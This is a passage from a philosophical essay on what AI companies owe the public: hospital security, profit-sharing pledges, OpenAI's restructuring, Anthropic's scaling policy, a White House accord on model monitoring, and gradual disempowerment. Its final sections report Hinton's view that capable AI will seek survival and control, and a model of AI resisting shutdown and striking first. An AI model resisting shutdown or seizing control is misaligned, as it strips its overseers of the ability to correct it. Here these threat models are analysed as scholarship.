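It is harder to say how far the company must go in looking for flaws. If checking one hospital's software costs £500, checking 10,000 hospitals costs £5 million. Five companies with equally good models could split the work for £1 million each, and each could fairly complain if the other four refused. But that complaint would not excuse any of them for keeping quiet about a flaw it had already found.

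The duty becomes stronger if the company keeps the model to itself. It may have a good reason, since criminals could use the model to attack the hospital. But then the hospital cannot use the model either, and the company resembles the dam's owner whose guard turns away the passing engineer. The company should check the most important systems itself or let people it trusts do so. A company with one ordinary model among twenty would not have this duty.

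The company may not send an agent into the hospital's network without asking, however strong its duty to help. That would leave the hospital exposed to a company that could enter whenever it thought it wise, and patients would have to hope the company was careful. The company can instead tell the hospital what is wrong and offer to fix it.

If the company's own model helped the criminals, the company would owe more than if they had used a rival's model or none, because selling a tool without reasonable precautions against its misuse is close to taking part in the harm.

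### Sharing the benefits

None of these duties gives a baby in a poor village any claim to a company's profits. The company has not harmed her, and she has not contributed anything. If she is ill and the company could easily pay for her medicine, a general duty of aid may apply, but it also applies to other rich firms and people. A claim to a share of the wealth from AI beyond what she needs requires another ground.

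Those who control powerful AI systems might owe something because they promised it. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world's output. Making this promise costs a company little while such profits are unlikely.

Suppose a company adopts a scale like the proposal's example. It gives nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of the slice between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 per cent of the slice between 1 and 10 per cent. If the world produces $100 trillion a year and the company makes $2 trillion in profit, it gives $9 billion from the middle slice and $200 billion from the top one, for a total of $209 billion. If it makes $90 billion, it gives nothing.

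Profit is a rather poor measure of power, though. A company that spends everything it earns on computers can have enormous influence and make no profit. Altman described OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". The clause would not have required such a company to share anything, however many lives it affected.

OpenAI already had a different arrangement. From 2019 it capped investors' earnings, and everything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that removed the nonprofit's right to this excess. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the original plan, reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company instead. That stake was worth about $130 billion, and the Foundation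 will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

To see what this change could mean, suppose the caps together let investors keep the first $1 trillion, and ignore the extra shares and the small stake the nonprofit held before.

| Total paid out over time | Public share under the caps | Public share from a 26 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
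| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stake is better for the public than the caps if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse if it becomes one of the richest organisations in history, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. Comparing the stake with the actual caps is harder, because Not For Private Gain could not find out the size of the current caps or the terms of the extra shares. The paper also raises the concern that shares which depend on growth within fifteen years will tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution.

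A promise is also a limited basis for an obligation. OpenAI owes more than a rival that promised nothing, and a rival could avoid the obligation by making no promise. Promises ordinarily work this way, but this is a weakness if the baby's claim is supposed to follow from the power of whoever controls the technology.

### OpenAI's fiduciary duty to humanity

Leading AI companies all claim to work for everyone's benefit. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compares their statements. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

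If the sentence is meant literally, OpenAI has a one-sided duty to people who have never paid it anything. The sentence was still on the company's website in June 2026, but its standing is uncertain. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, made OpenAI's for-profit company adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. According to Not For Private Gain, the Charter is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

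Newer documents leave out the sentence about fiduciary duty. Altman's five principles of April 2026 do not mention such a duty, and OpenAI (2026) presents them in its June public policy agenda as the core principles that guide its work. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had also removed all mention of safety from its mission statement when it restructured.

Others can still enforce some of the duty. *Not For Private Gain* explains that when directors of the for-profit company decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and the attorneys general can act if the Foundation neglects its mission. However, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review a year later, found that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the for-profit company's board. Those nine have to serve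 humanity as Foundation directors and, on most questions, weigh investors' interests as company directors.

Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, asks whether OpenAI can serve both humanity and its shareholders. Even without shareholders, serving humanity would be difficult because people's interests conflict. A translator may lose her work because a student can now translate for free, and no loyal agent could put both of them first. Serving humanity makes more sense as the test Fox-Decent and Criddle apply to states, under which people must be able to understand a decision as made on behalf of everyone subject to it. This test would rule out risking strangers' lives to beat a competitor, but it would not determine what OpenAI should charge for a subscription.

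If OpenAI deleted the sentence, a duty that came only from that declaration might lapse once people had fair notice. OpenAI would still have duties not to endanger strangers and to warn the hospital, because those duties did not come from the declaration.

### Whether a duty can depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that the company cannot commit to the latter on its own. An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic will do with its most capable models.

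| Situation | Anthropic's commitment in the appendix |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All relevant competitors can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
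| Competitors are close behind and some are careless | None to delay |

The last row covers cases where neither of the first two situations holds, which is also when a race seems most dangerous. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still lists the appendix in its contents.

Anthropic defends the change by pointing out that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Suppose that if everyone continues, there is a 1 per cent chance that the careful company's model causes a catastrophe and a 4 per cent chance that one of its rivals' models does. If pausing cuts the careful company's risk to zero but raises its rivals' to 6 per cent, the total rises from 5 per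 cent to 6.

This is compatible with a duty that comes from power, because the company's duty to protect people might hold whatever its rivals do, even if the best way to protect them depends on what those rivals do. A lifeboat crew should ordinarily stay out of a storm it cannot handle, but it may have to go if the only other crew is drunk.

Looking at rivals can also make a duty more demanding. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It promises that if a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. On the selection reading, a person with a general duty should do just this when somebody else is better placed to perform it.

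On the other side, the total does not show who imposes the risk. If the careful company continues, it exposes people to a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that it would cause. If it pauses, others expose them to an additional 2 per cent chance. Quinn would say that imposing the first risk requires more justification than failing to prevent the second. People who never agreed to either risk may also reasonably object to a company that endangers them for their own good. Lister lets some egalitarian duties depend on assurance about what others will do, but not the duty not to kill people.

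The figures are also guesses made by a company that wants to continue. If pausing raised its rivals' risk only to 4.5 per cent, the total would fall from 5 to 4.5, and the company should pause even if only the total matters. So the conclusion depends on whether pausing would raise the rivals' risk to 6 per cent or only to 4.5, which nobody can measure. Every developer could sincerely believe that it is the careful company and the others are the careless ones. Then nobody would pause, although everyone might be safer if they all did.

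Altman has rejected at least the crudest version of the excuse. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported in September 2026 that he said "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But his statement does not settle the disputed cases, in which continuing might be the less reckless choice.

Supporters of the new policy also make an argument about honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would trigger very expensive precautions or even a pause. That is a real defect, but the natural remedy is to have someone other than Anthropic decide when a model is dangerous. A driver who lies about his eyesight to keep his licence needs an independent eye test, and it would be odd to let him drive without one.

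People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The defence accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. A commenter on the post at the forum LessWrong replied that the old text read as unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change. Both can be right. Someone who keeps the right to change her mind has promised less than it seemed, but if she knows that people are relying on the stronger version, she owes them more than a reminder that she kept that right.

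Rivals' conduct can therefore affect how a company should protect people from dangers that others create. It is a much weaker reason for the company to create a danger itself, and someone outside the company needs to check the estimate that supposedly justifies doing so. A company that cites the race with its rivals as a justification must also do what it reasonably can to end that race. Anthropic accepts part of this, since it says it will press for rules that cover every leading developer and thinks third parties should judge developers' safety arguments.

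### The White House accord

Common rules could give each company assurance about the others. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The text, which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". It lists four layers of control:

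1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.

The signatories say they will do this whether or not the law requires it, and they don't make it conditional on what competitors do. In that respect the accord is stricter than the appendix to Anthropic's policy, although it contains much less about when a company must stop.

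The accord provides only limited assurance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who checks it and how. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The accord also covers only six companies, so it does nothing for a company worried about a careless developer outside that group.

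According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

These promises are almost entirely about avoiding harm. If companies kept them, Hugging Face or an Australian patient would benefit without having to buy anything. But the accord gives neither of them anywhere to complain, and it promises no one a share of the benefits. The companies also review their own conduct, as the East India Company's directors did in Burke's time.

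### Responsibility along the supply chain

The accord's principle that each company answers for its own technology leaves out many of Buddeberg's concerns. She distinguishes responsibility for what someone has done, responsibility for a task, and the obligation to justify one's conduct to the people it affects. She thinks debates about AI have focused on the first. She takes from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel the idea that people share a responsibility, even before anyone has assigned tasks, for discovering common problems and making sure that someone deals with them. This is close to the selection reading, but Apel also requires that the people affected be able to demand reasons and judge them.

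She combines this with Iris Marion Young's account of sweatshops. Young argued in 2006 that when many people's ordinary actions together produce an injustice, looking for a culprit excuses most of them. The shopper blames the brand, the brand blames the factory, and the factory blames the price it gets. On Young's "social connection model", everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to change it. Young held that what each should do is affected by their power, privilege, interest, and ability to act with others.

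Suppose an AI company buys labels from a contractor that pays the woman in Nairobi £1 an hour. Under Young's model, the company has a large share of the responsibility because it could pay the contractor more or insist on better terms. The student who uses the company's AI has a small share, which might mean supporting a campaign. The worker also has a share because, although she has little power, she knows the conditions, has the most to gain from changing them, and could organise with her colleagues. Buddeberg accepts that workers like her share responsibility, but recognises that they often depend on help from more powerful people.

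Young held that an exploited woman shares responsibility for ending her own exploitation, but not that she is to blame for it. It would be insulting to treat her as someone who can only wait for rescue. But a duty that everyone shares should not burden the weakest person most. She could lose her job for joining a union, whereas the company could meet much of its own duty by paying another few pence for each label.

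David Widder and Dawn Nafus found a related problem among engineers. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), they interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, often by joining modules that others had made. Many thought the questions in ethical guidelines were outside their power or their job. Sometimes they were probably right, since someone who writes a small module cannot know everything people will do with it. That is a good reason to give more of the work of addressing those questions to the company that assembles and sells the finished system, which can choose its suppliers and see more of the result.

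The human rights approach assigns responsibilities more clearly. The UN Guiding Principles cover the break-ins because the company's own agents carried them out, and the treatment of the woman in Nairobi because the company is linked to the contractor. They give her grounds for complaint however many others share the responsibility, but they do not require the company to warn the hospital about somebody else's software.

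Companies rarely quote Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The right does not depend on having contributed to the science, so it covers the baby in the poor village. But the duty to fulfil it falls mainly on states, and the article does not set the size of anyone's share. States could meet part of this duty by taxing AI companies, and Buddeberg would like these companies to pay more tax. Unlike the Windfall Clause or the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, a tax would also reach companies that had not promised to share their gains.

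## When the powerful no longer need other people's work

A government that taxed AI companies could share the money with everyone, but it would need a reason to. Governments today have a selfish reason to look after people, because a healthy and educated population does more work and pays more tax. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could remove this reason.

### The argument about incentives

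Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. States and firms invest in people because people earn them money or can threaten their hold on power.
2. AI will be able to do most people's work better and more cheaply.
3. States and firms will then get their money from AI, so spending on people will bring them no return.
4. Those that spend on people anyway may fall behind competitors that do not.
5. Most people will therefore lose their income, along with any means of demanding one.

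Suppose a government spends £8,000 a year on a girl's schooling for thirteen years, or £104,000 in all. Her education brings in an extra £180,000 of tax over her working life, so the government gains £76,000. If AI does most of the work she would have done, and the extra tax falls to £20,000, the government loses £84,000. Her parents may still want a human teacher for her, but Drago and Laine point out that the government would have no incentive to fund the school.

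Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by observing that economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. For example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because her own work is useful to somebody.

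If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with software, and people without wages have less to spend. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but AI could replace them too. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may be more effective at pursuing harmful results that are already profitable, and that trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a company uses its profits to lobby against regulation. In the end people might be unable to influence anything important or even to feed themselves. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

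### Losing the motive and losing the duty

These are predictions about what states and firms will do. Kulveit and colleagues say they are not judging whether present institutions are just. The girl needs to learn to read, whether the government gains £76,000 by teaching her or loses £84,000. The change in the government's finances therefore ends its duty to teach her only if that duty depended on the money.

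| Ground of the duty | What happens when the powerful no longer need people's work |
|---|---|
| Mutual advantage | The duty lapses, unless people have something else to offer or withhold |
| Fair return | People gain no new claims by working, but keep their claims for past work until someone repays them |
| Power, or a general duty that power assigns | The duty remains and may require more |

On the mutual-advantage view, people whose work is worthless to others are in a weak bargaining position, because cooperating with them produces no surplus to share. A defender of the view might advise workers to bargain for a lasting income now, while the powerful still need them. But Gauthier's reason for being the kind of person who keeps agreements is that others will then cooperate with you, and the powerful would lose that reason once they no longer needed partners.

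If the duty rests on power, it does not depend on how useful people are to the powerful. Suppose a firm earns £1 billion a year, and supporting the 10,000 people of a nearby town would cost £100 million. The townspeople can support themselves, so the firm has little reason to help. Then AI takes over their jobs and raises the firm's income to £10 billion. The townspeople now need help, and £100 million has fallen from 10 per cent of the firm's income to 1 per cent. On the selection reading, much more of the general duty to help now falls on the firm.

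The duty would be stronger if the firm also blocked other help. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy. People who had lost their jobs could not then go back to growing their own food. The owners would be like the smallholder who padlocks the only track to a spring.

### A return for work already done

People can be owed a fair return even after their work is no longer needed, for example when they helped to build the machine that replaced them. A woman who has driven a bus for forty years helped to keep a city running, and her taxes helped fund universities that trained AI researchers. If a machine replaces her at sixty, the people who profit may still owe her something.

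However, this claim eventually runs out. Suppose a man loses his job at thirty-five, and a fair return for what he has contributed is £200,000. At £10,000 a year, the payments stop when he is fifty-five, though he may live another thirty years and never find work. His newborn daughter has contributed nothing. He could leave her part of his claim, but a child whose parents had never been able to work would inherit nothing.

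Fair return is therefore a good argument for pensions and compensation, but a poor one for a permanent income for everybody. It also gives the most money to people who had good jobs before AI arrived, and they probably won't be the people who need it most.

### Whether people are still needed

Drago and Laine's first premise is a little too cynical. States also pay for the care of people with severe disabilities from birth, who will never repay the cost in tax. Their relatives vote, so their care may still depend partly on leverage, but it is hard to believe that every relative, nurse and taxpayer is calculating a return. Still, the money for this care does seem to come from an economy that has needed most people's work.

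The powerful still need other people's work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not caused widespread displacement, although employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This gap could arise if firms hired fewer beginners but still depended on experienced staff. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of American output has stayed at about 60 per cent for over a century, through the introduction of the tractor and the computer.

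Neither figure is very reassuring about the longer term. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI is taking over the first tasks and collapse shortly before it can do all of them. A country on that path could have good wage figures for years before the collapse.

The model assumes that AI eventually takes over every task. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share. If progress stopped when AI could do half of people's work, people could still withhold the other half.

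### What happened in oil-rich states

The closest thing to historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or another resource and need little tax from their people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, the size of the Muslim population, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and each state's earlier form of government. He estimated that a state as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait lost 1.5 points because of its oil.

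The effect was much larger in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also tested the idea that people who pay no tax do not demand a say. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes were more democratic. But allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent, so taxes seem to explain a small part of that effect. John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had produced revolts but little pressure for democracy.

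Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding in 2011. Oil states may differ from other states in ways that have nothing to do with oil, and bad government may leave a country with little to sell but oil. They collected data going back to 1800, compared each country with itself over time, and found no resource curse. Ross's original result was open to this challenge because he had reported in a footnote that oil was no longer significant when he used a similar method.

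Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Oil had no strong effect on democratisation before the 1970s but a pronounced one after about 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers. Andersen and Ross think this is because foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s.

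Later work mostly supports the view that oil harms democracy, with exceptions. When Lall used statistical estimates to fill the gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data, he found that oil harmed democracy after the nationalisations. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that varied considerably by region and institutions. The association may even be positive in Latin America, where, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries had on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

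If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, a resource makes a government less dependent on its people only when the government gets the money from it. Profits from AI go first to companies. Drago and Laine expect governments to tax a growing share of those profits, and suggest tracking that share. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

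Most of this research is about whether oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies, not whether it ruins existing democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that found oil with a weighted mixture of similar countries that did not. Oil harmed democracy in most of the 12 in the long run, but not where democracy was already strong. Norway, the usual example of such a democracy, saved its oil money in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and the country still needs nurses, teachers and engineers. Norway's institutions have survived a reduced need for people's work, but no country has yet reached the point of not needing that work at all.

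Drago and Laine also quote a comparison of two dictatorships by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. If so, the threat of revolt gave people bargaining power even when a ruler did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work against a government that could use AI to detect a revolt early and drones to put it down.

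### Votes, shares and laws

Citizens of a democracy don't need to threaten revolt, because they can vote for a share of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this makes people depend even more on the state. People would lose their economic influence over the government, which could influence them through the income it paid them.

A vote has an effect only if officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. A president who ignored an election or a constitutional right to an income today would need thousands of them to cooperate, and many might refuse. If AI did their jobs and obeyed only the president, neither the vote nor the right would restrain him much. This is a good reason to keep people in some of these jobs even when AI could do them more cheaply.

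People with shares in AI companies would have an income without working, and it would depend less directly on the government's goodwill. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that such property could remain safe even if human labour became completely obsolete and AI systems owned property themselves. Property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it, so AI systems that took what people owned would weaken the rule that protected their own possessions.

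But a rule can survive exceptions. In the 1970s almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world seized the assets of foreign oil companies, as Andersen and Ross describe, and people there went on owning houses and shops. AI systems might find it just as easy to follow a rule that protects only AI property and not human property. Property rights also don't help people who own nothing, unless somebody first gives them a share.

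Votes, shares and laws could replace labour as leverage for some people. They are of little use to a woman in a country with no AI companies, who cannot vote where the companies pay tax, owns no shares in them and has no right to sue them. If obligations depend on leverage, nobody who controls AI owes her a share of anything.

### When an AI system is the stronger party

In these examples, people mostly still control the AI. If an AI system became more powerful than everyone, people would be in the position of the hamlet. Two proposals for making that situation safer correspond fairly closely to the power view and the reciprocity view, although both concern what would move an AI system to treat people well, not what it would owe them.

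Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, wants developers to give AI systems "maternal instincts". He told a conference in Las Vegas that any clever AI system will soon try to stay alive and gain more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He thinks people should not try to dominate such a system, and said that it will replace him if it does not parent him. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother.

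A mother cares for a baby who has nothing to trade, so an AI system with the same instinct could protect people even after their work had become worthless. Somebody would first have to know how to produce that instinct, and Hinton said he did not, according to Entrepreneur. The instinct must also last once the system can alter itself. Hinton expects most such systems to keep it because they would not want people to die. This is plausible, since a mother who loved her child would not take a pill that stopped her caring whether he lived, but it assumes that developers get the instinct right the first time.

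They would also have to make the instinct care about the right people. The mother in Sen's example recognises an obligation that comes from her power, whereas an instinct can be highly partial. Many kind mothers would take the last medicine in the shop for their own sons, and an AI system with their instincts might do the same for its users at everyone else's expense. Even an impartial system would leave people under a master, though a kind one. Children usually outgrow their mothers' control, but Hinton's proposal gives people no prospect of outgrowing the AI's.

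Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, assume that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours, and their argument does not rely on kindness. At present a company owns its AI system and has good reason to switch it off if a replacement would serve the company better. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to destroy it, which in turn gives the system a stronger reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to strike first.

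Threatening the AI system with punishment would add little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A promise not to switch it off would be hard to believe, and so would a grand peace treaty, because a breach might leave nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might then trade computing power for a cancer drug. Each exchange would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of billions more exchanges would make peace more valuable than war.

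This works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people may have something to sell for much longer than most expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do 100 units of research or 50 repairs, and a person can do one unit of research or five repairs. The system is better at both, but five repairs would take it six minutes, enough time to do 10 units of research. If the person does the repairs in exchange for five units of research, the system gains five units, and she gets five times the research she could have done herself in that hour.

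However, the person also needs food, a home and electricity. If the AI system could use the same land and energy to do an extra 20 units of research an hour, it would gain more by taking them from her than by trading with her. Comparative advantage only makes trading with her better than ignoring her. A court could change that calculation only if it could enforce a judgment against the system.
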